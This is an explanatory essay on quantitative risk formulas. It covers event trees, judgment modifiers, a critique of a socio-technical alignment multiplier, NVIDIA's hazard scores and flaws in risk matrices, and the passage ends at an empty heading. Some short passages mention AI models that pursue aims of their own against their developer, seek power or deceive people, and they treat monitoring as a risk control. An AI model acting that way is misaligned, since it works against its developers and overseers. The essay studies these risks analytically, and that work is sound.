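# Adding alignment and management judgments to quantitative risk formulas

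## Probability, consequence and the idea of a modifier

Quantitative risk assessment estimates numerically how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. Nuclear regulators use it to decide which plant systems deserve the most attention, and operators of chemical works and offshore platforms use it to find the failures that contribute most to their risk. Most of the numbers come from records of past failures, such as how often pipes leak or pumps fail to start. These records pool many sites and leave out much that an inspector might notice on a short visit, such as poor training or a habit of putting off repairs.

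Some analysts adjust the calculated risk with a modifier, a number based at least partly on judgment that they multiply by the estimate or add to it. Some risk formulas for artificial intelligence now include judgments about how well a system suits the people who use it, or about how a model is disposed to behave.

### Risk as a set of triplets

The word "risk" has no settled meaning. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis appointed a committee to define it when the society was new. The committee worked for four years, gave up, and suggested that authors each explain their own usage. Engineers usually start from an earlier paper. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. One answer to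 all three makes a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its likelihood and xᵢ the damage it would do. To get a single number out of the set, analysts multiply each likelihood by its consequence and add up the products. The sum is the expected harm:

E = Σ pᵢ xᵢ

If the likelihoods are in events per year and the damage is in dollars per event, E comes out in dollars per year.

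Kaplan and Garrick thought the popular formula "probability times consequence" was misleading, because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can have the same product. They preferred to say "probability and consequence". The expected harm is only the mean of a risk curve. The full curve shows, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much damage.

Likelihood can mean a frequency or a probability, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to multiply it. A frequency counts events per unit of time and can be larger than one, while a probability has no unit and lies between zero and one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *PRA Basics for Regulatory Applications* (2016), an American training course, teaches a method for reactors in which the event that starts an accident has a frequency and every later event has a probability. Kaplan and Garrick note that an analyst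 is usually unsure of the frequency itself, and they express that doubt as a probability curve over its possible values. A judgment about a site's management could shift this curve or only widen it.

### An event tree with two barriers

An event tree is a diagram of what can follow from one initiating event, such as a leak or a train passing a signal at danger. It branches at each barrier, a technical or human safeguard that either works or fails, and every path ends in an outcome. *Event Tree Analysis (ETA)*, a teaching text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, calculates the frequency of an outcome by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event, f, by the probability of success for each barrier that works along the path and by the probability of failure, q, for each barrier that fails.

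An imaginary chlorine store leaks once in ten years on average, so f = 0.1 per year. The first barrier is an automatic shut-off valve, which fails one time in ten (q₁ = 0.1). If the valve fails, an operator has to close a second valve by hand, and in one case in five the operator fails to do this in time (q₂ = 0.2).

| Path | Frequency per year | Damage | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
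| Automatic valve works | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | $10,000 | $900 |
| Automatic valve fails, operator succeeds | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.008 | $100,000 | $800 |
| Both fail | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002 | $10 million | $20,000 |

The expected harm is $21,700 a year, and more than 90% of it comes from an accident that the store should have once every 500 years on average. A store that lost exactly $21,700 every year would have the same expected harm but a very different risk curve.

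The multiplication is valid only if the barriers are independent, meaning that the failure of the first does not change the chance that the second fails. Otherwise q₂ has to be the conditional probability that the operator fails given that the automatic valve has failed. *Event Tree Analysis (ETA)* notes that such figures are not always easy to find.

### Words, scores and numbers

Many risk assessments contain no arithmetic of this kind. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a 2012 manual from the US standards agency, distinguishes three approaches, including qualitative and quantitative assessment. A qualitative assessment sorts risks into categories such as low, moderate and high. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) describes the results as adjectives. A quantitative assessment uses numbers that keep their meaning and proportions outside the assessment, so 0.002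 accidents a year is always twice 0.001.

Semi-quantitative assessment lies between qualitative and quantitative assessment. It uses scores or bands, such as a scale from 0 to 100 divided into five bands, and the values have meaning only within that scheme. NIST treats the difference between 36 and 70 on such a scale as fairly significant, but not the difference between 70 and 71. A score of 70 does not necessarily mean that a risk is twice as great as one with a score of 35.

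Judgments about management or alignment are usually first expressed as words or scores, and a modifier brings them into a quantitative formula by multiplication. Whether the result is meaningful depends on what kind of number the score is. NIST warns that an assessment loses much of its rigour when analysts bury subjective judgments in the figures.

### What a base rate leaves out

Analysts run that danger because the figures they would otherwise use can hide differences between sites. The values of f, q₁ and q₂ for a real store would normally be base rates, the frequencies of failure across a reference population of similar equipment or operators. Williams and Hurst (1992), in *A Comparative Study of the Management Effectiveness of Two Technically Similar Major Hazard Sites*, objected that generic failure rates imply the same average for every site, whatever the quality of its safety management.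 They compared two British companies that stored bulk chlorine and ran practically identical plant. The two looked much the same on base rates alone, so Williams and Hurst used a management factor, a multiplier computed from a safety audit, to tell them apart.

In principle, analysts could use a site's own history, without an audit, to adjust a general frequency to that site. Kaplan and Garrick describe the method for a turbine trip, an unplanned stop of a power station's turbine. The analyst starts with a probability curve for the frequency of trips, based on experience at similar plants, and then uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability on new evidence, to update the curve with the number of trips at this plant so far.

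The method works well for common events but helps little with the worst path in the chlorine example. If the double failure occurs at random with a frequency of 0.002 a year, the chance of twenty years without one is about 96 per cent. At a store where the frequency is twice as high, the chance is about 92 per cent. Twenty years without a double failure are therefore almost no help in telling the two kinds of store apart, so an auditor's opinion of the staff starts to look valuable.

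### Five ways to enter a judgment

Suppose an auditor visits the chlorine store, finds the operators badly trained, and concludes that this doubles the danger. There are several ways to add this judgment to the risk formula, and they give different answers. In the table, M is a multiplier of 2, and a is an allowance for accidents missing from the tree, here a $10 million accident with a frequency of 0.0005 a year. The last row depends on an assumption about how training affects operators, explained below.

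| Form | Formula | $10 million accidents per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modifier | E = Σ pᵢ xᵢ | 0.002 | $21,700 |
| Multiplier on the total | E′ = M × E | unspecified | $43,400 |
| Multiplier on one branch | q₂′ = M × q₂ | 0.004 | $41,500 |
| Multiplier on the odds | q₂′/(1 − q₂′) = M × q₂/(1 − q₂) | 0.0033 | $34,900 |
| Added term | E′ = E + a | 0.0025 | $26,700 |
| Condition | q₂′ = Σ P(operator fails given m) × P(m) | 0.0037 | $38,530 |

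The simplest and least precise modifier multiplies the total. A multiplier of two doesn't show whether accidents have become twice as frequent or twice as harmful. It also doubles the $900 a year from leaks that the automatic valve stops by itself, even though the operators' training can't affect that loss.

Applying the multiplier to the operator's branch corrects this, because the first path keeps its old value. A related approach attaches factors to each scenario inside the sum. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) quotes a formula of this type from Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety, which includes exposure and vulnerability as well as probability and severity. When the judgment is severe, a branch multiplier can produce an impossible probability. With M = 10, the operator's probability of failure would be 2.

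Applying a modifier to the odds of failure, rather than to the probability, keeps the resulting probability below one however large the modifier is. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a failure probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.25. Doubling those odds gives 0.5, which is a probability of one third, and multiplying them by ten gives a probability of about 0.71. For rare failures the choice hardly matters, because the odds and the probability are almost equal. Doubling either one turns a failure probability of 0.001 into 0.002, to within a fraction of a per cent.

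An added term is appropriate for harm that the tree leaves out. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear power plants, complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a scenario called "other" and asking what probability to assign it. They pointed out that there is always some evidence about that probability, since presumably no accident of an unlisted type has happened yet.

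Added terms and multipliers give very different results as a site gets safer. If better pipes cut the frequency of leaks a hundredfold, the expected harm falls to $434 a year when the multiplier is applied to the total, but only to $5,217 with the added term. Nearly all of that $5,217 comes from the allowance, which the new pipes do not change.

The last form treats the judgment as a statement about the site's condition, m, and lets the failure probability depend on that condition. Suppose that a third of all stores have badly trained operators, who fail with probability 0.4, and that operators elsewhere fail with probability 0.1. The average over all stores is 0.2, the base rate in the example. An auditor who is certain that this store belongs to the bad third should use 0.4, the same result as setting M to 2. An auditor who is 90 per cent sure should use 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37. This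 form needs more data than the others, but it explains the factor of 2 and accounts for doubt about the diagnosis. NIST's manual has a similar concept, "predisposing conditions", which are features of an organisation or its surroundings that make a threat more or less likely to end in harm.

A condition can also affect several barriers at once. Suppose the stores with badly trained operators also neglect their valves, so that the automatic valve fails with probability 0.2 there and 0.05 elsewhere. The average is still 0.1, but the chance that both barriers fail, averaged over all stores, is now 0.03, while multiplying the two base rates gives 0.02. The original tree therefore understates the frequency of the worst accident by a third, even though each of its inputs was correct on average.

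### Two meanings of alignment

People now want to put judgments about alignment into risk formulas. In one of its two senses, socio-technical alignment, the word means how well an AI system, its human operators and the organisation around them fit together. Flehmig and colleagues propose to multiply the risk by a score for this fit. Their example is a station that fuels ships with liquid hydrogen, where an AI system predicts whether escaping gas will reach a flammable concentration and warns the control room. Alignment is good if the staff understand the system's task and limits, the operators know their work and the safety culture is strong. It is poor, even if the technology is reliable, when nobody has trained the operators and the organisation puts speed before safety.

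Model alignment is how far an AI model's own goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a threat model in April 2026 that covers actions that are contrary to Claude's constitution (the company's statement of how the model should behave) or otherwise self-evidently undesirable. It excludes honest mistakes and intentional misuse. A wrong forecast from the hydrogen software would be an honest mistake, not a failure of model alignment, but the socio-technical score is meant to reflect an operator's readiness to trust that forecast too easily. Model alignment can also fail where the socio-technical score is good, because a model with aims of its own could work against its developer even in a company full of competent, well-trained people.

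How to enter the judgment is an open question in both cases. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), research on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, has so far made limited use of established risk methods. Anthropic states its overall conclusions in words. Its Risk Report of August 2026 raised the company's rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

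But the report also contains an equation. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, explains that Anthropic writes expected catastrophic harm as a sum of terms, splits some of these into products, and then argues from what it believes about its models' alignment that most of the factors are low. An auditor of a chlorine store has a base rate to correct, but misaligned models have caused no catastrophe from which to calculate one, so the starting values also have to come from judgment.

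## A proposal to multiply risk by a socio-technical alignment score

In December 2025 Flehmig and colleagues proposed to put socio-technical alignment directly into the risk formula. They take Kaplan and Garrick's set of triplets and place a new variable, STA, in front of it:

R = STA × {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

STA is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value of 1 is neutral and leaves the risk unchanged, and anything higher increases it. The scale therefore runs against the variable's name, because a site where the AI system, its operators and the organisation fit together badly gets a high score. The value is a function of three other scores:

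STA = f(T, H, O)

Here T, H and O stand for the technical, human and organisational sides of alignment. Flehmig and colleagues do not specify the function f.

They looked for an existing risk expression with an explicit term of this kind and found none. They describe the search as targeted rather than exhaustive, and it concentrated on three international risk management standards and two works on AI risk. Industrial methods had such terms decades earlier. Williams and Hurst published their management factor in 1992, and *PK8200*, a Norwegian course text (Vatn, 2024), describes a 2001 method that adjusts figures such as the frequency of gas leaks for conditions such as staff competence.

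Flehmig and colleagues accept that STA could also apply to advanced software without AI, but they think it is more necessary for AI. People write the rules of a conventional algorithm, while an AI system derives its own by optimising an objective, and often nobody can interpret the result. AI systems can also develop abilities that nobody planned. Flehmig and colleagues cite language models that turned out to be able to give instructions for making biological weapons. A program that forecasts the spread of hydrogen is unlikely to develop unplanned abilities. Opacity is the more relevant problem at a fuelling station, since an operator who cannot see why the program predicts a flammable cloud has little basis for deciding whether to believe it.

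### The liquid-hydrogen case

The paper's case study is the liquid-hydrogen station, where ships take on fuel, a process called bunkering. The authors compare a naive design with a safeguarded one, which adds monitoring of the AI system and input guards that check its incoming data.

Their event tree starts with a hydrogen dispersion (A). The AI system either predicts that the gas will reach a flammable concentration (B) or fails to (B*). After a correct prediction, the tree branches again into C or C*, depending on what happens next at the station. If B and C both occur, the crew completes the bunkering. If B* or C* occurs, the outcome depends on a shutdown, which either succeeds (D) or fails and results in an accident (D*).

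The safeguarded design looks better on a conventional reading of the tree. The AI system misses fewer flammable clouds, so missed predictions cause fewer accidents. Failures at C* also become rarer, and more ships get their fuel without a shutdown. Flehmig and colleagues mark these changes with arrows for "more" and "fewer" and put no probabilities on the branches.

They then argue that the safeguards might not reduce the risk at all. If nobody explains the monitoring properly, technical alignment gets worse. The operators' task becomes more complex and demands more competence, which harms human alignment. The AI system, the monitor and an experienced operator may also disagree, and the organisation needs new procedures and training to handle this. Any of these problems could change the probabilities at B* and C*, and together they could make the safeguarded station more dangerous than the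 naive one.

STA should capture this, but the authors do not give it a value for either design. They say only that the socio-technical factors may reduce or amplify the risk, "depending on deeper assessment".

This is too little to validate the variable, and Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that formal validation would take more rigorous, empirical testing. They argue from plausibility, assuming that an analyst using an ordinary event tree will overlook the operators' difficulties and that STA will include them. No observation could have counted against them, because they allow the score to raise or lower the risk. A real test could begin with several assessors independently scoring both designs. If their scores differed widely, the variable would fail without any need to compare it with accidents. If they agreed, an experimenter could use a simulator to test whether operators mishandle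 more warnings in the design with the worse score.

### Multiplying a set

A more basic difficulty is that the formula multiplies a set of triplets as if it were a number. Nobody can double a scenario such as "hydrogen escapes and the shutdown fails". An analyst could double all the likelihoods or all the damages, but the formula does not specify which.

Doubling the likelihoods seems the more natural choice, because the case study is mostly about how often a prediction or a response fails. To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose that a station has one hydrogen dispersion every five years, or 200 in a thousand years. In the naive design, the AI system misses one flammable cloud in ten, the operators mishandle one correct warning in ten (the failure at C*), and the shutdown fails one time in twenty. The safeguards' designers intend to halve the rates of missed clouds and mishandled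 warnings. In the third row of the table, the AI system misses half as many clouds, as intended, but the extra alarms confuse the operators, who now mishandle one correct warning in five.

| Outcomes per 1,000 years | Bunkering completed | Safe shutdown | Accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive design | 162 | 36.1 | 1.9 | 200 |
| Safeguards work as intended | 180.5 | 18.5 | 0.98 | 200 |
| Safeguards confuse the operators | 152 | 45.6 | 2.4 | 200 |
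| Safeguards as intended, likelihoods × 2 | 361 | 37.1 | 1.95 | 400 |

In the third row, the safeguarded station has more accidents than the naive one, as Flehmig and colleagues fear. But this result comes from an ordinary event tree with one changed probability and does not use STA. Flehmig and colleagues concede that the traditional equation can include socio-technical attributes as latent variables, meaning influences hidden inside the probabilities, but they object that analysts may then neglect them.

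The last row applies an STA of 2 to the tree that the designers hoped for, which doubles the safe shutdowns and successful fuellings as well as the accidents. Every dispersion has exactly one outcome, so 400 outcomes need 400 dispersions, and the only consistent interpretation is that hydrogen now escapes twice as often. Bad management might cause that too, but in the case study the AI system matters only after the hydrogen has escaped. An analyst could avoid this problem by applying STA only to the accidents and subtracting the extra accidents from the other outcomes. That would be a reasonable but different formula, and the analyst would have to choose which outcomes to reduce.

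A defender of the formula could avoid these problems by reading "×" to mean only that alignment and risk affect each other, not that they are multiplied. But the numbers on the scale would then lose their meaning too, because 1 is neutral only if multiplying by it changes nothing. A score of 1.4 would mean only that the station is somewhat worse than neutral, which an assessor could write in words.

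### The limit of two

If the multiplication is literal after all, the scale's upper limit of 2 is too low for the situation in the case study. In the table, confused operators raise the number of accidents from 0.98 to 2.4 per thousand years, which would take a multiplier of about 2.5. With a multiplier of 2, the formula gives 1.95 accidents, barely more than the 1.9 of the naive design.

More generally, if an event tree gives the safeguarded design less than half the risk of the naive design, and the naive design has a neutral score, no permitted value of STA can make the safeguarded design the more dangerous of the two, even though STA is meant to account for safeguards that backfire. For example, a station could install a monitor that causes its operators to ignore every alarm, and the formula would still give the design with the monitor a lower risk if the event tree had put its risk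 below half that of the naive design.

The score can lower a risk far more than it can raise it, even though 1 is the midpoint between 0 and 2. Halving a risk offsets doubling it, but the scale continues far below one half. An assessor who admires a station could give it 0.01 and cut its calculated risk a hundredfold, while one who is appalled by another station could at most double the figure. This imbalance would favor a company that wants permission to build, and the case study contains no evidence to support it.

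It is also unclear what kind of station should get a neutral score. If the tree uses base rates, a score of 1 should mean an average site. Vatn describes a scale centred on the average for factors that influence risk, with 0 for the industry average, −1 for the worst imaginable state and +1 for the best state achievable within a reasonable time. The average would be hard to establish for AI-assisted hydrogen bunkering. If the analyst instead estimated failure rates for this station and its staff, those rates already include some of the misalignment, and STA would count it again.

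### Three scores and one number

The assessor must first combine three scores into one, and nobody has chosen a rule for doing so. Suppose that all three use the same scale as STA, and that a station gets 0.5 for technical alignment, 1 for human alignment and 2 for organisational alignment. Averaging the scores gives about 1.17, which makes the estimated risk 17 per cent higher than the station's event tree implies. Multiplying them gives 1, which leaves the estimate unchanged, and taking the worst score gives 2, which doubles it.

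Averaging the scores lets good software make up for bad management, which is sensible if clear warnings help even a careless crew. Using the worst score is better if managers put speed first and overrule every warning, because the quality of the software then makes little difference. Multiplying the scores treats them as separate influences that compound, but the result can fall outside the permitted range, since three scores of 2 give 8. Flehmig and colleagues list how to weight the dimensions among the open problems, along with the shortage of data and of people with the expertise to judge.

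A single number for the whole station also hides which failures cause the accidents. When the safeguards in the example work as intended, the accidents divide almost evenly, with 0.5 per thousand years following a missed prediction and 0.48 following a mishandled warning. If the operators are confused, the first figure stays the same and the second rises to 1.9. Nearly 80 per cent of accidents then happen after the AI system has given a correct warning, and an engineer who knew this would retrain the operators or simplify the alarms. Multiplying the original tree by STA keeps the even split, so the engineer might conclude that half the problem lay in the predictions and spend the money on a better AI model.

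### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

There is an older risk equation for AI in which the multiplication sign does not quite mean multiplication. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, gave it as:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hendrycks and Mazeika use "hazard" to mean how severe and how prevalent a source of danger is. Exposure is how much people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. A chemical plant can reduce the hazard of a leak by using less dangerous chemicals, the exposure by building far from where people live, and the vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. They call the equation "notional" and add that "×" merely indicates interaction. The equation describes the risk from one hazard, and they calculate the expected risk from several hazards by weighting each by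 its probability.

The later textbook by Hendrycks writes the probability and the sum out in full:

Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

The sum runs over hazardous events h. This version shows that raising any factor raises the risk and that reducing any factor to zero for an event removes the risk from that event, but it is not meant to be rigorous either. *Risk Decomposition*, a study page for the textbook, applies the idea to icy roads, where grit reduces the hazard, staying at home reduces the exposure and a seatbelt reduces the vulnerability.

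The equation has an advantage over STA even without numbers, because each factor applies to a particular event. A seatbelt makes a driver less vulnerable to crashes but not to floods, and the index h marks that difference. STA has no such index, so an assessor cannot use it to record that bad training matters for mishandled warnings but not for a cracked pipe.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also account for both kinds of alignment without adding another factor. They count safety culture and management among the sources of hazard. Work on what they call systemic safety, which covers the organisations and institutions around an AI system, can reduce hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Model alignment mainly reduces hazard, since a model that does not seek power or deceive people is less dangerous. Monitoring reduces exposure, and making systems robust against attacks and unusual situations reduces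 vulnerability. Socio-technical alignment would therefore already affect the existing factors, and anyone who also multiplied the result by STA would have to explain what STA measures that those factors do not.

But it is easy to treat notional equations as real ones, and Hendrycks and Mazeika do this themselves. They extend theirs by dividing by the "ability to cope", or how well people could recover from an accident. They write that humanity's ability to cope might be zero if it lost control of a powerful AI system, and that the equation then shows the risk is "limitlessly great". To reach this conclusion, they have to literally divide by zero, although the equation's other operations only indicate interaction.

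Treating a risk as infinite would be of little use, because halving the hazard would leave it infinite, as would any other precaution short of removing the danger completely. In the same section, the authors make the more useful argument that raising a system's reliability from 99 to 99.9 per cent would make permanent failure ten times less likely. An analyst who had entered the risk as infinite could not show this improvement.

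### STA as a prompt

The best defence of STA is that it makes people consider factors that event trees usually omit. An analyst who ignores socio-technical alignment has in effect set STA to 1, probably without noticing. If STA is in the formula, someone has to write down that 1 and justify it to a regulator. Flehmig and colleagues hope for something like this when they write that the equation may foster awareness of socio-technical attributes and so improve design.

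The omission is real. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that older methods of analysing accidents often trace a chain of events from a root cause to a failure, which leaves out feedback loops and indirect causes. Their examples of indirect causes include operators who stop responding to alarms and managers under pressure to produce more. Both could matter at a hydrogen station, and neither has its own branch in the tree. But multiplying the tree's result by a constant does not represent a feedback loop. If false alarms make operators ignore the monitor, and managers respond by adding more alarms, the danger grows over time while STA stays at the value the assessor gave it.

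A prompt can also work without a scale. The useful part of the case study is a short list of questions about the new safeguards: whether anyone has explained the monitor to the people who have to use it, whether those people are competent to do the more complicated job, and what they should do when the AI system and the monitor disagree or when both contradict an experienced operator. An analyst can answer these in words and then decide which branch of the tree each answer affects. In the invented example, nearly all the answers affect C*, and changing that one probability produced the result that STA could not.

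Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, take a similar approach to a wider range of AI systems. They break likelihood and impact down into 64 factors that an assessor can observe or document. To estimate how likely a biased decision is, an assessor finds out whether anyone has tested the system for bias, how diverse the affected population is and how often such incidents have happened before.

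Murphy and Matthews also consider whether each factor affects likelihood or impact. System complexity, for instance, can make a failure both more likely and more damaging, so they split it into two factors. Model complexity counts towards likelihood, and the system's autonomy counts towards impact, because a system that acts without human oversight can do more damage when it fails. Their method adds up scores, so it does not produce a number of accidents per year, and neither does STA. The advantage of their method is that a reader who doubts an assessment can look up the evidence for each factor. For the hydrogen station, that evidence would include the operators' training records and how they responded to correct warnings in drills.

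## What kind of number a judgment score is

Adding up scores, as Murphy and Matthews do, assumes that every step on a scale is the same size. Multiplying by a score also assumes that a 4 stands for twice as much as a 2. An assessor who picks "poor" from a list of four words has usually made neither claim.

### Three kinds of scale

Scales differ in how freely someone can renumber them without changing what they record. On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only an order. A company that grades its training from 1 to 4 could replace the 4 with a 10 and still record the same facts, because the order of the grades would not change.

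An interval scale also has equal steps. The difference between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius is the same as the difference between 20 and 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so only the unit is arbitrary. A leak rate that doubles when measured per year also doubles when measured per decade.

| Scale | Renumbering that changes nothing | What the numbers support | Example |
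|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | Higher or lower, the maximum, the median | Training graded from 1 to 4 |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding another constant | Also differences and averages | Degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Also ratios, such as "twice as much" | Leaks per year |

If a permitted renumbering changes a conclusion, the conclusion depends on the choice of numbers. Suppose the chlorine store rates its hazards from 1 to 4 for likelihood and for severity, and multiplies the two. A corroded pipe gets 3 for both, and an overfilled tank gets 2 for likelihood and 4 for severity, so the pipe is more urgent, by 9 to 8. If the store had numbered the same four severity levels 1, 2, 3 and 10, the tank would be more urgent, by 20 to 9, with no new information about either hazard. Adding the scores has the same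 problem, because the hazards tie at 6 with the first set of numbers, but the tank leads by 12 to 6 with the second.

If the pipe scored at least as high as the tank on both scales, and higher on one, no renumbering could put the tank first. Renumbering can reverse the order of two hazards only when each is worse in one respect. If hazards are spread evenly and independently over four levels of likelihood and four of severity, about 28 per cent of randomly chosen pairs are of this kind, and the share grows with every scale added.

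### NVIDIA's score from 1 to 64

The chip company NVIDIA uses five such scales to score the hazards of its AI models. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set out the current version, which applies from August 2025:

Risk = likelihood × severity × observability

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1, for a very low probability, to 4, for a high one. Each of the other four scores is 0.5, 1 or 2. For example, a permanent hazard gets 2 for duration and a transient one gets 0.5. A latent fault gets 2 for detectability. The lowest possible product is 1 and the highest is 64.

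A hazard with a high probability and middling values for everything else scores 4 × 2 × 2 = 16. A hazard with a low probability that is permanent, instantaneous and latent, but localised, scores 2 × 4 × 2.5 = 20, so it ranks higher. If NVIDIA had given high probability a 10 instead of a 4, the first hazard would score 40 and the order would reverse. If hazards were spread evenly over the levels of all five scales, the order of about three quarters of pairs would depend on the numbering in this way.

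The digits also match real frequencies poorly. If "very low" meant one chance in a thousand and "high" meant one in two, the second hazard would be 500 times as likely as the first, but the score would treat it as only four times as likely. Severity is stranger still, because it consists only of duration and speed of onset. Apart from a level of predictability called "localized", nothing in the score reflects how many people a hazard harms. The irrecoverable loss of one file gets the full 4 for severity because it is permanent and instantaneous, while an epidemic that builds up gradually and kills thousands gets 2.5.

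Simkin and colleagues consider the relative level of risk across models and types of hazard far more valuable than the exact figures, and they think a common score helps engineers decide which trade-offs to make. But renumbering the levels can change how the risks compare. In their sample analysis, disinformation starts at 49, and three controls (blocking toxic prompts, limiting how fast users can send requests, and adding a hidden watermark) bring it down to 5. The published levels cannot produce 49, since the nearest possible scores are 48 and 64. Nobody could check the apparent 90 per cent cut by counting false stories, because no level corresponds to a count of anything.

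NVIDIA also has a preliminary assessment, and its arithmetic is easier to defend. Assessors rate a model from 1 to 5 for its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and keep only the highest rating. The head of a business unit must approve the detailed assessment if that rating is 4, and an independent committee must approve it if the rating is 5. This method assumes that a 4 for autonomy is comparable with a 4 for intended use, but not that a 4 is twice a 2. Relabeling all three scales with the same five increasing numbers would not change who approves each model's assessment.

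Multiplied ratings also turn up in research on AI models. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for scientific safety risks, scores a model's answer to a hazardous question as:

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

H rates the severity of the question from 1 to 5. E rates how executable the answer is, and N rates how much new risk it adds, both from 1 to 4. The least useful answer to a question of the highest severity scores 5 × 2/8 = 1.25, less than the 2 for a complete answer to a question of severity 2. If the highest severity were coded as 10 instead of 5, the first answer would score 2.5 and look worse than the second. R is different because it is 0 if the model substantively refuses and 1 if it does not. A refusal gives no help at all, so this zero is real and multiplying by it makes sense.

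More elaborate calculation cannot correct weaknesses in the inputs. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) starts with likelihood times impact, adds modifiers for factors such as governance and deployment, and then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. The simulation can show how far a final score might move, but if the inputs are only ranks, the result is still a range of ranks.

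### What Cox showed about risk matrices

Many organisations put their scores in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, and colour the cells green, yellow or red. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examined how well the colours agree with quantitative risk, defined as frequency times severity. The test is generous because it assumes that real quantities lie behind the categories. Even so, typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10 per cent). They can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which Cox calls range compression.

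Cox then asked what a sensible matrix would have to look like. The blog Eight to Late explains the argument in *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), with probability and impact both running from 0 to 1. Cox imposes three requirements:

- Every risk in a red cell must be greater than every risk in a green one (weak consistency).
- A rise in probability and impact together must not lead straight from green to red without passing through another colour (betweenness).
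- Cells that contain equally large risks should have the same colour, at least where the colour is red or green (consistent colouring).

The first requirement alone rules out a red cell next to a green one. Suppose that both cells cover probabilities from 0.33 to 0.67, and that green ends and red begins at an impact of 0.67. A risk with a probability of 0.65 and an impact of 0.65 is then green with a product of 0.42, while a risk with a probability of 0.35 and an impact of 0.7 is red with a product of only 0.25. This happens because points of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, and the edges of cells are horizontal or vertical, so some curve always crosses the shared edge.

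The requirements leave only one way to colour a three-by-three matrix. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the rest are yellow. Even that matrix can rank a larger risk below a smaller one. A probability and an impact of 0.35 give a risk of 0.12 in a yellow cell, while a probability of 0.3 and an impact of 0.95 give 0.29 in a green one. Many organisations use matrices that don't meet these requirements. A Society of Petroleum Engineers review found that most of the papers it examined had inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

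Cox's most damaging result for risk matrices concerns hazards whose frequency falls as their severity rises. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, restate it for a two-by-two matrix where frequency = z − severity. If z = 0.75 and each axis is divided at 0.5, a hazard with 0.375 on both axes is "low" and has a risk of 0.14, while a hazard with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 is "medium" and has a risk of 0.065. Every medium hazard on this line has a smaller risk than every low one, so a coin toss would rank them better than the matrix does.

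Negative correlation is common in practice, because people work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. Vatanpour and colleagues therefore tested the idea on twelve infection hazards from blood transfusions in Canada, where the correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81. Range compression was obvious, as the "low" category held risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold spread. But the matrix put none of the twelve hazards in the wrong order across its categories. Errors appeared only when the researchers added hazards generated from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, landed in "medium", while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was in "low".

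The experiment confirms that the error can happen with realistic figures, but gives little indication of how often. The chance of finding an error was also limited because the severities were themselves judgments, which the researchers converted to powers of ten from 10 to 100,000.

### Using scores only for screening

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends fully quantitative methods instead. But Vatanpour and colleagues would keep the matrices to start a discussion about priorities, as long as the result informs the decision rather than determining it. They also report a compromise from Alberta, where drinking-water suppliers assign numerical scores to frequency and consequence, then multiply them to place each risk in the matrix. That probably avoids the worst errors, but it depends on the scores being right.

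*Applying HFMEA to reduce the incidence of puerperal infection after cesarean section* describes how a hospital team used scores to screen possible failures. The team rated each failure from 1 to 4 for severity and for probability, multiplied the two ratings, and treated a product of 8 or more as high risk. Screening requires less of a score than a risk formula does, because the exact product doesn't matter once it reaches 8.

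Which failures count as high risk still depends on the numbers assigned to the levels. In the hospital's table, a failure that leads to an infection several times a year scores 8 and counts as high risk, but a catastrophic outbreak that occurs once in 5 to 30 years scores 4 and does not. If the severity levels were numbered 1, 2, 3 and 10, the outbreak would score 10 and count as high risk. A team that flags too many hazards wastes some time and soon notices, but it may never look again at a hazard that the screen has removed. A rule that every catastrophic failure gets a closer look, whatever its probability, would depend only on the order of the severity levels.

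### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

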